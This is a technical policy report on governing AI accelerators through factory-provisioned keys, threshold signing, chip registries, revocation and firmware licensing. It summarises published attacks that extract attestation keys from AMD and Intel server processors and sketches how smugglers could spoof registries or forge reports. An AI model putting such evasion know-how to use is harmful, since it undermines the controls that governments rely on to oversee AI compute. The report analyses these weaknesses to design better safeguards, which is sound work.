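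The tachograph shows that governments with different interests can accept a common root and still handle routine certification themselves. But the stakes were lower than they would be for AI chips, and most members share a court and a body of law. Russia also requires its own cryptographic module in tachographs for domestic transport. China or the United States could similarly accept an international root for exported accelerators and insist on a national one for military systems.

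Drivers still cheated despite the cryptography. They put a magnet near the gearbox sensor, so that a genuine device with a genuine key recorded a moving lorry as parked. Newer models check the sensor's readings against satellite positions and other signals. An international authority for accelerators would similarly vouch for a chip's identity, but the chip's owner could still feed false information to whatever measured its use.

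A single international body would need a host country, staff and a building, and each of these gives somebody a way to pressure it. Dividing the signing power among several offices would reduce that risk.

### Three signatures out of five

A three-of-five threshold signature requires at least three of five offices to sign together. The toy example from the first section, where the secret key was 7, shows how. To sign the message "2", the signer multiplied seven 2s together to get 128, then divided by 33 and used the remainder, 29, as the signature.

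Suppose five offices replace that signer. A set-up computer hides the 7 in a formula with two random multipliers, here 2 and 1:

share of office *x* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*²

Offices 1 to 5 receive the shares 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The computer then erases the key and the formula. Some systems let the offices create their shares together, so that no computer ever has the whole key.

If the first three offices pooled their shares, they could recover the key:

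3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

The three offices can sign without pooling their shares. Office 1 multiplies ten 2s, office 2 multiplies fifteen, and office 3 multiplies twenty-two. Another computer cubes the first result, multiplies it by the third and divides by the cube of the second. This leaves 30 + 22 − 45 = 7 twos, or 128, and dividing by 33 again leaves 29. A chip can check the signature exactly as before, and the signature doesn't show that three offices produced it. Other groups of three use different multipliers. In a real system the numbers are enormous, and each office sends only a remainder, which doesn't reveal its share.

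Offices 1 and 2 together know only that the key equals office 3's share minus 15. Since that share could be any number, they learn nothing about the key.

The arrangement protects against two dishonest, hacked or coerced offices. If each office independently had a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of three or more being compromised in the same year would be about 0.12 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and offices in allied countries would not be independent, since one government might put pressure on several.

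Three offices can also block any decision by refusing to sign. Suppose two of the five belong to an American bloc, two to a Chinese bloc and one to a neutral country. The neutral office can give either bloc a majority. Requiring four signatures would force the blocs to agree, but either bloc could then block every decision on its own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that in a smaller group of three states, two could hold the system hostage and make demands of the third.

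Deadlock is much worse if chips stop working when an approval expires. That could happen under the scheme Petrie and colleagues suggest, in which firmware is updated every three months and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states might set the rules. If the quorum could not agree on an update, data centres would begin to shut down. One remedy is to let fewer signers extend the existing version, but a state could then vote for stricter firmware in public while secretly signing an extension for its own data centres. The 2025 paper suggests that chips prove which version they run and refuse to return to an old one.

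It is hard to prove that nobody signed a secret extension, although anyone who has a signature can prove it exists by producing it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that proving no such signature exists would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. For firmware, the paper proposes a simpler method in which the chip counts separate signatures from different signers. This makes the signers visible and lets the chip require more of them for some kinds of update than for others. For example, a routine security fix might need two, and a new limit on use might need four.

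Instead of threshold signing, many organisations keep the whole key in one HSM that signs only after enough people approve. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on the custody of digital assets, notes that ordinary HSMs do not support the partial calculations that threshold signing needs. Keeping one key is easier, but everyone must trust that HSM and the country where it sits, which rivals may refuse to do.

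To protect its main signing key, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, requires at least three of seven cardholders to take part in each signing ceremony. In February 2020 it had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open. Two months later, as the pandemic stopped travel, it produced signatures to last nine months instead of the usual three. A scheme for AI chips would also need to allow for such disruptions.

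A group that needed three of its five members to sign could approve the root, the certificates for individual factories and any firmware that changed the rules, but it could not sensibly consider millions of chips one at a time. Machines at the factories would still sign for each chip, so a corrupt factory could certify fakes until somebody noticed. Factory audits and counts would therefore still be needed.

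### What a certification record would contain

Proposals for chip registries usually call for a few basic entries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an advanced chip, from fabrication to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the chip's location and declared purpose, and would have customs officers check shipments against the registry. A factory certificate would need more detail about production, and companies closely guard some of that detail.

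| Entry | Who would supply it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Design, mask revision and layout hash | Designer and foundry | Unannounced products and how often the designer corrects faults |
| Chip identifier and public key | Packager | Total output, if the identifiers run in order |
| Lot, wafer and die position | Foundry | Yield, the share of dies that work |
| Results of the attestation test, firmware version and debugging status | Packager | Known weaknesses in particular chips |
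| Factory, date and counts of finished and scrapped chips | Foundry and packager | Capacity and problems at each site |
| First buyer and shipment | Designer | Customers and the size of their orders |
| Later owners and current location | Owners and resellers | Data-centre sites and expansion plans |

A competitor can estimate total output from a few entries if the identifiers are sequential. If the competitor sees 20 identifiers from a series that starts at 1, and the highest is 96,000, a standard estimate is 96,000 × (1 + 1/20) − 1, or about 100,800. Random identifiers prevent this. Caliptra calculates a certificate's serial number from a hash of the chip's public key, so the numbers don't reveal the order of production.

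Yield is harder to hide from anyone who reads the records. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies and the registry lists 39 finished chips from it, about 65 per cent survived fabrication and packaging. The foundry's other customers and its competitors would find that figure valuable. The regulator may need it too, because a factory reporting an unusually low yield might be hiding good chips among the rejects.

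The factory could keep the detailed record and give the registry only a hash of it, together with the chip's identifier and public key. It would add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that nobody could guess the contents by hashing likely entries. An inspector could later ask for the full records of a few hundred chips and check them against the hashes. The factory could not rewrite any of those records without the check revealing it, and competitors would learn little from stolen hashes. The check would not reveal an entry that was false from the start.

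Comparing counts from different companies is one way to catch false entries. If the foundry reports shipping 50,000 dies and the packager reports using 42,000 and scrapping 7,500, then 500 are missing. Someone has to watch the scrap being destroyed, or the packager could hide the missing dies by reporting 8,000 scrapped.

The registry would also need to check later transfers. Before accepting a sale, it could require the seller and the buyer to sign for it and the chip to answer a challenge. This would expose an ordinary dealer selling relabelled parts. But a smuggler who owned shell companies on both sides of the sale could provide both signatures, and the chip's answer would prove only that it was working, not where it was. The registry would still need location checks or inspections.

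Each person or agency should see only the records their task requires. A customs officer needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether a chip's listed owner matches the shipping papers. An auditor needs the factory's counts, and an investigator may need one chip's whole history. A foreign government might reasonably ask for totals by country, or for the right to check a sample, without receiving the addresses of private data centres. An enemy who obtained a copy of the full registry would learn where to find much of the world's AI computing power.

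Registries of what chips do, rather than where they are, would expose even more. In one version that Scher and Thiergart describe, operators would record the workloads they run, including the model, project and size of each job. These records would not give strong guarantees, because an operator could probably falsify entries or split one large job into several. A factory mandate does not depend on workload records, and including them would give companies a good reason to oppose the simpler registry of chip locations.

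### The federal record in the 2026 bill

Representative Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the U.S. House defence bill would permit a record with a much narrower purpose. It would let the Commerce Department list exported chips and demand the data from the companies that handle them, but wouldn't require the department to keep a record.

The federal record would start when a chip is exported, whereas a factory registry would cover every chip from the start. The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, where smugglers can also buy them. The record would also contain no production counts unless Commerce decided it needed them, and without those counts officials could not use the record to find chips that a designer had sold secretly. A foundry might object that it can't tell which of its dies will be exported.

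The amendment protects the information by applying section 1761(h) of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, which broadly keeps export-control information from public release. The Commerce Secretary can release it if doing so is in the national interest, and the relevant congressional committees can ask for it. Commerce must also explain how the rules will work in countries that require companies to store data domestically or restrict its transfer.

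The text does not specify how long Commerce may keep an entry, how an owner could correct one, or whether allied governments could consult the record. Because it does not require a separate body to hold the record, the department that grants export licences would also keep the list of chips, decide who had broken the rules and control access to the evidence. An American exporter can complain to Congress about a mistake, but a data-centre operator in Malaysia would have to persuade its American supplier to raise it.

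## What happens when a chip's keys are extracted

Even if a factory provisions a device key correctly, the chip's owner may be able to extract it. The owner can keep the chip in a laboratory for years and buy more of the same model to practise on, ruining several of them. Under a factory mandate, the owner may also be the party the regulator wants to monitor.

Today's attestation mainly protects tenants from a server's operator, who may use hostile software. Chipmakers generally don't promise to protect a server from somebody who opens it. A regulator can't accept that limit, though researchers often do. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large generative models, assumes the H100's hardware is sound and excludes physical attacks such as swapping GPUs.

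### Keys taken from server processors

The best-documented extractions come from server processors, which had attestation keys before AI accelerators did. AMD's first design gave each processor one fixed key. By 2019 researchers had shown that an attacker who controlled a server's software could copy this key and forge reports for any firmware version. An update couldn't fix this, because it didn't change the key.

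AMD's later processors use a versioned key. Each processor has a permanent root secret and hashes it repeatedly to produce the secret behind its attestation key, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, version 20 gets the result of 235 rounds and version 21 the result of 234. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so a thief with version 20's secret can't work out version 21's, and updating the firmware makes the stolen secret out of date. This protection fails if the thief obtains the root secret.

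Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report extracting keys from an AMD EPYC 7413, a Milan-generation server processor. They needed control of the server's software and stored firmware, but did not have to open the machine. They could then forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. Another team extracted keys from three generations of AMD processors in 2021, but that method required physical access.

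AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, published in May 2026, describes the first step of the attack as an old one that firmware has blocked since 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the extraction, because the attack depends on that earlier flaw. The firmware block gives some protection against an intruder on an up-to-date server, but much less against an owner, who can put the old firmware back because the flaw is in permanent code (see "Features fixed in the chip or changeable by firmware").

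Intel's processors have had similar problems. Intel accepted that two attacks published in 2025, on servers with the older DDR4 memory, could reach attestation keys, but said it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop such attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that servers with the newer DDR5 memory were also vulnerable. With physical access to a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, they extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. They spent less than $1,000, using equipment available second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. With the key, they could sign reports for software on any computer, protected or not.

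The researchers also tested AMD's latest server processors and recovered keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, rather than the processor's own attestation key.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update could change the memory encryption in current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations, as it had also said a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). At the time, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside research.

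Vendors fix flaws that an update can correct. AMD released an update for a weakness in how its processors loaded low-level code, and let customers confirm through the attestation report that a server had the update. But that confirmation is useful only while the report's signing key is secret.

### What the findings mean for AI accelerators

Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key, not a key from an NVIDIA chip, to make an unprotected computer look protected. They then presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running without protection. The researchers explained in SecurityWeek that protected virtual machines on the server's main processor are the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system. The check on the newer Blackwell GPUs, described in the first section, also depends on that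 processor.

The GPU's signature was genuine, so a regulator could still rely on it to show that a particular GPU existed and was switched on. But evidence about which computer the GPU was in, or what software was using it, also depends on the server's processor, and an owner could forge that part for under $1,000. A factory mandate that covered only accelerators would not change the server's processor.

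*PAGE404* (2026) describes a way to break the isolation between users of a GPU. Other work from that year describes how attackers can raise their privileges on a GPU by corrupting its memory. These attacks threaten other customers' data and perhaps any governance function that runs in software, but they do not reveal the fused device key.

Nobody appears to have published an extraction of that key from an NVIDIA or AMD accelerator. The cheap method in TEE.fail would not transfer directly, because it relied on memory modules in slots and an accelerator's fast memory is inside the package. The lack of a published extraction is only modest reassurance, though, because security researchers have studied server processors for longer and few of them can afford to ruin accelerators that cost about $31,000 each.

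### One chip, one model or one authority

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many chips rely on it. Suppose a regulator has registered 100,000 accelerators of one model, and a smuggler buys 1,000 of them and sends them to a banned buyer. To hide this, the smuggler needs cheap computers at the approved site that can answer the regulator's challenges in place of the missing chips.

If each chip has its own key, the smuggler has to extract 1,000 keys. A regulator who discovers the fraud can revoke those 1,000 certificates without affecting any honest owner.

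If the whole model shares one key, the smuggler needs to extract it only once for their computers to claim to be any of the 100,000 chips. Revoking the key would also withdraw trust from 99,000 honest chips. Android phones have had this weakness by design, because Google's compatibility rules suggested giving the same attestation key to at least 100,000 phones of a model so that apps could not use the key to track one person's phone. Attackers don't always need to extract these keys, since phone makers have leaked some themselves, knowingly or not, according to Guardsquare (2026), which sells security software for apps.

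If the smuggler steals the signing key of the authority that certifies the chips, they don't need to open any chips. They can generate 1,000 or a million new keys on an ordinary computer and certify them all. Revoking the authority's certificate makes every genuine chip fail its check too. The genuine chips' own keys are still secret, however, so a new authority can certify them again if someone kept a list of their public keys from before the theft. Using separate authorities limits the disruption. If ten factories each had their own authority and made 10,000 chips, replacing one authority would affect about 9,900 honest chips.

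| | Key unique to one chip | Key shared by the model | Authority's signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts needed to hide 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| What the thief can impersonate | One chip per key | Any of the 100,000 | Any number of chips that never existed |
| Honest chips that revocation affects | None | 99,000 | 99,000, or about 9,900 with ten separate authorities |
| Repair | Replace or re-enrol the stolen identities | Give every chip a new key | Issue new certificates for the existing keys |

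Giving each chip a unique key limits the damage from an extraction only if the verifier checks which chip signed. In the TEE.fail experiments, the key from one Intel machine was enough to pass the applications' checks because they accepted any genuine Intel processor. Some operators have since started to verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. A registry built from factory records would give a regulator such a list from the start.

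### How revocation works

Someone first has to notice that the keys have been extracted. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google learns of leaked phone keys by analysing attestation data, finding keys on social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from security researchers. These methods work partly because people share stolen phone keys. A smuggler who extracts an AI chip's keys for private use has no reason to post them online.

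The issuer then has to name the affected certificates. Google publishes a list that gives each listed certificate's serial number, its status (revoked or suspended) and sometimes a reason, such as a stolen key, a compromised authority or a software flaw. Identifying the certificates is simple when a particular key has leaked. It is harder when researchers show that a whole chip model is vulnerable, because the issuer then knows that somebody could have copied any of 100,000 keys, but not whether anybody did. It could revoke all the certificates, suspend them until inspectors have visited, or do nothing, which is effectively how AMD responded to Shen and Qin.

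Next, every verifier has to learn of the change. Google usually updates its list within several days of discovering a leak, and verifiers refresh their own copies from time to time. If the update takes four days and a verifier refreshes daily, a stolen key may work there for up to five days after the discovery. For accelerators, the verifiers might include customs offices, cloud companies and foreign regulators, and a smuggler would look for the one slowest to update.

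Replacing a root certificate takes longer, because each verifier holds its own copy. Google changed its Android root in 2026 as a planned improvement. It told developers to add the new root by January, began using it in February, and finished moving newer phones to it by 10 April. Verifiers without the new root now reject most modern Android devices, according to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices. Verifiers must also keep the old root, because older phones can't change their keys. If someone stole the old root's signing key, it would therefore be hard to block the thief without also blocking those phones.

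The last step is to decide what honest owners may do. Google usually delays revocation if it can securely give the affected devices new keys, and it considers how many people the revocation would harm. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that before Google could replace keys remotely, the owner of a phone with a revoked key had to have the manufacturer repair it to regain access to protected services.

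The owner of a data centre would have more to lose. Under an attestation mandate, a revoked chip could keep working while the owner waited for an inspector. Shavit assumed that each inspector could handle 1,000 chips a year, so re-enrolling 99,000 uncompromised chips would take 99 inspectors a year of work. Chips with a design like Caliptra's could use spare fuses to create a new identity during the visit, and others might need replacing. Under a use-limiting mandate, revocation could stop the chips altogether. Where a verification system can also enforce rules, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would suit this kind of revocation.

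### Revocation lists and short-lived certificates

With a revocation list, a certificate stays valid until it is listed. The alternative is a short-lived certificate that the issuer must keep renewing. Google moved Android towards short-lived certificates to let phones recover after a compromise and to keep secrets out of the factory, according to *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022).

Under the older method, manufacturers put attestation keys into phones at the factory. Under the newer one, which Google calls remote key provisioning, it works as follows:

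1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware. The factory reads out the public key and uploads it to Google, and the private key never leaves the phone.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates temporary attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
3. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificates that are generally valid for up to two months.
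4. The phone repeats the request when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

If Google learns that a phone runs compromised software, it can withhold new certificates until the owner installs a fix, and it can revoke a single device's key. The change to this method took years. Bires wrote in 2022 that Google would require it from Android 13, but only phones that launch with Android 16 depend on it entirely.

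For accelerators, the greatest advantage of short-lived certificates would be that a verifier without an up-to-date revocation list could still reject an old certificate. A stolen temporary key would also become useless within two months, even if nobody noticed the theft. But a thief who extracted the chip's permanent private key could keep requesting new certificates until somebody noticed the theft and told the issuer to refuse.

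Short-lived certificates also make every chip depend on the issuer. With certificates that last 60 days, 100,000 chips would need about 1,700 renewals a day. If each chip waited until its last day to renew and the issuer went down for two weeks, about 23,000 certificates would lapse. If chips renewed halfway through the period, they would have 30 days to spare and none would lapse. Clusters kept off the internet would need another way to send requests and receive certificates.

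A foreign government may worry more that an American issuer could withdraw trust from its data centres within 60 days by refusing to renew. "Who would hold the keys and the records" discusses this custody problem.

Google's design would also need one large change to work for a registry of accelerators, whose purpose is to connect keys to particular devices. The design gives each app a different attestation key and keeps the server that checks a phone's identity from seeing those keys, so that even Google can't connect them to a particular phone.

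### When a copied identity would show up in a registry

A copied identity is easiest to find when the original chip is still in use. Suppose a thief copies the key of a chip in Singapore to make an unregistered accelerator in Frankfurt look legitimate. If landmarks near each city receive quick replies from the same identity ten minutes apart, the registry's records conflict, because a chip cannot travel about 10,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

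A registry could detect a copied key without knowing any chip's location by giving each chip a new random number at every check and asking for that number at the next one. If two chips held the same key, the first to check in would receive the new number, and the other would later present an old one. This would show that somebody had copied the key, but not which chip was genuine, so an inspector would have to visit. The original chip would need protected memory to store the number.

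Neither method works if the original chip stays offline. In the example of the 1,000 smuggled chips, the real accelerators are offline in another country and only the cheap computers at the approved site respond, so each identity appears once, at the correct place. Alpay and Alpay's partial solution is to measure the pattern of delays inside a particular GPU, which a copied key does not reproduce. But a smuggler might record the measurements before shipping the GPU and replay them, so someone at the site would probably need to run the check.

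Forged certificates are easier to find if the verifier looks up the public key in the registry, because the factory never reported the chips they describe. A verifier that checks only the signature would accept the forgeries. Copies of scrapped chips would stand out if the packager had recorded the scrapping honestly. If all chips of the same model share a key, a copy would not stand out, because thousands of chips would normally present that key.

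### Whether extraction defeats the mandate

One view is that a single successful extraction makes the device key useless, because the regulator can no longer tell a genuine answer from a forged one. The people most likely to extract keys are also the ones the regulator most wants to catch. The other view is that device keys can be useful even if they can be extracted, as long as extracting each chip's key costs the evader more than they gain by hiding the chip.

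The price of the equipment is a poor guide to the cost per chip, because a smuggler can reuse the equipment. At the older estimate of $170,000, it would add $17,000 per chip to a scheme involving 10 chips, but only $170 per chip to one involving 1,000. The cost of extracting a key from each additional chip matters more. If the chips share a key, that cost is zero, so unique keys are the minimum requirement for the second reading to hold.

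Protection that sometimes ruins the chip would raise that cost. Suppose an attempt to extract a key succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise destroys the chip. For each success the smuggler ruins (1 − *s*)/*s* chips on average. At about $31,000 a chip, the cost of each hidden accelerator is

31,000 × (1 − *s*)/*s* dollars.

If a smuggler gains $10,000 on each diverted chip, extraction becomes unprofitable once *s* falls below about 76 per cent, so a design that ruined one chip in four would just be enough. If a government valued each hidden chip at $100,000 above its price, the design would have to ruin more than three in four. Both gains are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out labour, equipment and the risk of prosecution. If extraction always destroyed the chip, the thief would have its identity but no accelerator to disguise with it.

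The attacks on server processors cost far less than these figures. Neither Shen and Qin's method nor that of Chuang and colleagues requires destroying the processor, so each additional key might cost little more than a technician's time. If accelerators proved equally vulnerable, the first reading would be right about remote attestation.

Another argument for the second reading is that an evader has to fool inspectors as well as computers. Engineers distinguish tamper resistance, which makes a secret hard to reach, from tamper evidence, which makes an attempt leave a mark. Tamper evidence, the standard Ansari recommends, works best against an owner who keeps an accelerator at its declared site but forges its reports, because an inspector can examine the altered chip. It does not work when the chip has been diverted to another country, but the inspector should then find a cheap computer at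 the declared site in place of the accelerator.

A seal has to enclose everything an attacker might use. In the TEE.fail experiments, the equipment was outside the processor, so a seal on the processor's package would not have recorded the attack. A seal on the whole server might have, but owners would then need supervision for routine repairs. An attack through software, like the one on AMD's Milan processors, could leave every seal intact.

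A unique key in each chip, hardware that destroys some chips when someone tries to extract their keys, and unannounced inspections would probably make extraction not worthwhile for a reseller who wants to hide a few hundred chips. A state, however, can spread the cost of a laboratory over tens of thousands of chips and refuse entry to inspectors. If it lets them in, they can count the accelerators without relying on the keys.

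## Features fixed in the chip or changeable by firmware

A designer can publish new firmware for chips it sold years ago, so a regulator that accepted a factory's certificate in 2026 might by 2028 depend on code written after the factory signed. A mandate could avoid this by requiring the features to be in parts of the chip that nobody can change, but then nobody could fix flaws in them.

### Who can change what after a sale

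Engineers can place a rule at any of five levels. The table starts with the hardest to change.

| Level | Example | Who can change it after sale | How to repair a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fixed at fabrication | A block that checks licences | Nobody | Replace the chip, unless firmware can avoid the faulty circuit |
| Permanent start-up code | The first check of a firmware signature | Nobody | Correct it in newly made chips |
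| One-time fuses | A device key or a minimum firmware version | Whoever the chip lets burn more fuses, though nobody can restore a burned one | Use spare fuses, if any remain |
| Signed firmware | A rule that slows an unlicensed chip | The holder of the signing key, if the owner installs the update | Publish a new version and block the old one |
| Ordinary software | A program that reports a server's location | The owner | Install a new version at any time |

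Permanent start-up code is the first set of instructions a chip runs when it gets power. The foundry builds it into the wiring, so every copy of the chip has the same code. It mainly checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. An owner who could replace the start-up code could also remove this check.

Most features combine parts that differ in how easily they can be changed. A licence check might need a circuit that checks signatures, a key stored in fuses and a firmware rule for halting the chip. Whoever controls the most easily changed part can usually change the result, so a factory that certified only the circuit would not be guaranteeing that the whole check works.

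### Start-up code that nobody could patch

In April 2018 security researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA processor in Nintendo's Switch console. Anyone with one of the nearly 18 million consoles sold by then could make it run software that Nintendo had not approved, and no update could remove the flaw. Consoles made later had corrected chips. Nintendo could still ban modified consoles from its online services, but these still worked offline.

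Apple had a similar problem in September 2019, when a researcher released a tool that exploited a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). The tool worked only on a phone connected to a computer, and its effects ended when the phone restarted. Newer iPhones did not have the flaw, but it remained in the older ones permanently.

Both flaws posed only a modest danger to most users, because exploiting them required physical access to the device. A regulator would have more reason to worry, since the chip's owner has that access and may be the adversary. The flaw in AMD's Milan server processors is closer to the regulator's problem, because an owner can bring it back by reinstalling old firmware.

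A designer can reduce the risk by keeping the permanent code short, because engineers can test a few thousand instructions much more thoroughly than a whole accelerator. Code that checks a signature is easier to keep short than code that enforces a rule about which AI training is allowed.

### Off-switches built into the circuits

James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, wrote or co-wrote the three main designs along this scale, so where they agree they are not independent evidence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is the closest to the fixed end. It would scatter thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator, and each block would work like this:

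1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends that number to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring, then raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as sending packets of data left or right.

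The chip stops unless it receives approval, because an owner could block a message telling it to stop. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat the work for each chip. The blocks in the main design hold no secrets, so the key thefts described in the previous section would not help an attacker.

Ten thousand blocks would add only about half of one per cent to an H100's transistors. This estimate assumes 40,000 transistors per block, which the paper rounds up from a signature checker of about 9,000 logic gates with four transistors each. It leaves out the wiring that carries numbers and licences to and from the blocks, and the paper acknowledges that scattering so many blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

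The paper's figure for communication is less consistent. It estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. But at 16 bytes per number, 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes, and 10 kilobytes would cover only about 600 blocks. Neither amount would burden a network, but the operator of a site kept off the internet may object to sending out anything that looks random, because outsiders can't tell whether it contains stolen data.

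Signing the licences would be a larger task. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second. Enough machines could do this, but the requests would come too fast for a committee to review.

Because nobody can repair a block after sale, the paper relies on varying the blocks' designs. Some blocks could use a different signature method, in case quantum computers break the first one. Others could avoid random-number generators, which are hard to inspect, by combining a permanent block number with a counter that burns one fuse per licence. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 fuses per block.

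A third kind would use no cryptography. The factory would store 10,000 secret bits in the block and give the authority a copy. Each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of these bits, at positions the block chose at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 of the bits, or half. The eavesdropper would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence, which allows 2²⁵ possibilities. At one guess a second, trying them all would take just over a year. Because these blocks hold secrets, the authority would have to protect its copy like any other store of keys.

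Variety protects better against a flaw that lets attackers in than against one that locks honest owners out, because every block has to work for the chip to compute correctly. If, for illustration, one block in a million wrongly rejected valid licences, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one bad block. Manufacturers already find and switch off many defective circuits at the factory, but a fault that appeared after two years in a data centre would be harder to deal with.

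Hardwiring the public key carries a similar risk. It stops a factory worker from burning in the wrong key, but if a thief copied the authority's private key, every chip with the matching public key would accept forged licences for the rest of its life. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. Since one set of masks prints identical dies, each batch would need at least one mask of its own.

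Even in this design, the circuits permanently require a licence but don't determine who gets one. The authority could license everyone one year and refuse a whole country the next without changing the hardware.

### Offline licensing and rollback protection

Offline licensing can also run in firmware, as Petrie (2024) proposed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. In this design, a licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. The chip accepts the licence if the identifier matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used, and the signature is valid. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles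 a second.

The chip has to record which licences it has used, or an owner could reuse the same one forever. Fuses are the safest place for this record because nobody can reset them, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, then for the chip to work for five years, each licence would have to last 18 days with 100 spare fuses, or three months with 20. A regulator that wanted to stop a chip by withholding its next licence might therefore have to wait that long, or longer if the owner had saved up unused licences.

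Firmware licensing also depends on rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an old version. Suppose a chip runs version 5, and somebody finds a way round the licence check. The designer publishes version 6 and tells owners to install it. During the update, the chip burns a fuse that records 6 as the lowest version it will start. Version 5 still has a valid signature, but the chip will no longer start it.

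This works only on chips that have installed the update. An owner who prefers version 5 can keep it indefinitely, and Petrie warns that a single faulty release could stay useful to such owners for the life of the chip. He therefore wants each attestation report to include the lowest version the chip will accept, so that a regulator can see who has updated. New chips could leave the factory with the minimum already set. For chips already sold, he suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

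According to public documentation, the H100's rollback protection comes from a separate controller that checks the firmware before the GPU starts. This appears to be the security chip that Gu and colleagues found on some boards. If so, a rule written only for the accelerator die could fail to cover the chip that provides this protection.

Rollback protection also gives more power to whoever signs the firmware. If version 7 contained a rule that the owner thought illegal or dangerous, the owner could not return to version 6 after installing version 7. Petrie's design also stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the chip designer could use a single update to replace the regulator.

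### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up cards that NVIDIA wanted gamers to have. A company spokesman said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another to keep anyone from removing the limit.

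NVIDIA accidentally removed its limit on Ethereum mining within weeks. In March 2021 it released a test driver containing code meant for internal development, and the limit disappeared on some computers. The company withdrew the driver, but copies stayed on the internet and the cards already sold could still run it. In May NVIDIA began selling cards that the leaked driver did not unlock. A year later a mining company found a way to remove the limit from most cards with software. Ethereum stopped relying on miners in September 2022, and NVIDIA removed the limit with a new driver the next month.

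A signature check would have passed the March driver, because NVIDIA itself had released it. Rollback protection would not have helped either, since the faulty version was the newest. NVIDIA could publish a corrected driver, but a miner had no reason to install it.

The comparison has limits. The card had to recognise one kind of calculation among many, whereas a licence check only has to stop the chip, so Petrie expects it to be simpler to build. A company might also take more care over a rule backed by a treaty than over one that protected the supply of games hardware. But a regulator would still depend on the company getting every later release right, including those made for unrelated reasons.

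Thieves who steal signing certificates can also release harmful software. In February 2022, a group that had broken into NVIDIA's network demanded that the company remove the mining limit and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but other criminals still used them to make malicious programs look genuine.

### A separate processor with replaceable rules

The third design is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues put the rules on a "guarantee processor", the second processor in the protected enclosure described in the first section. That hardware would be permanent, while the rules would be delivered as signed updates.

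The designers might not need a new accelerator for this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours changing the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. A large training run has to send its data through this controller, and a company other than the accelerator's designer can make it. The processor could then compare the traffic with the work that the owner declared. However, an attacker can more easily separate a component added after manufacture from the accelerator, so the enclosure would have to cover both.

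Firmware updates can be voluntary if the chip only has to prove how its owner used it. The chip's signed report shows which version of the rules was running, so anyone who wanted proof under newer rules could reject the report. If the chip has to enforce the rules, an owner could ignore an unwelcome update. *Technical Options* addresses this with a licence that specifies the lowest acceptable version. When the licence expires, the chip stops until the owner updates.

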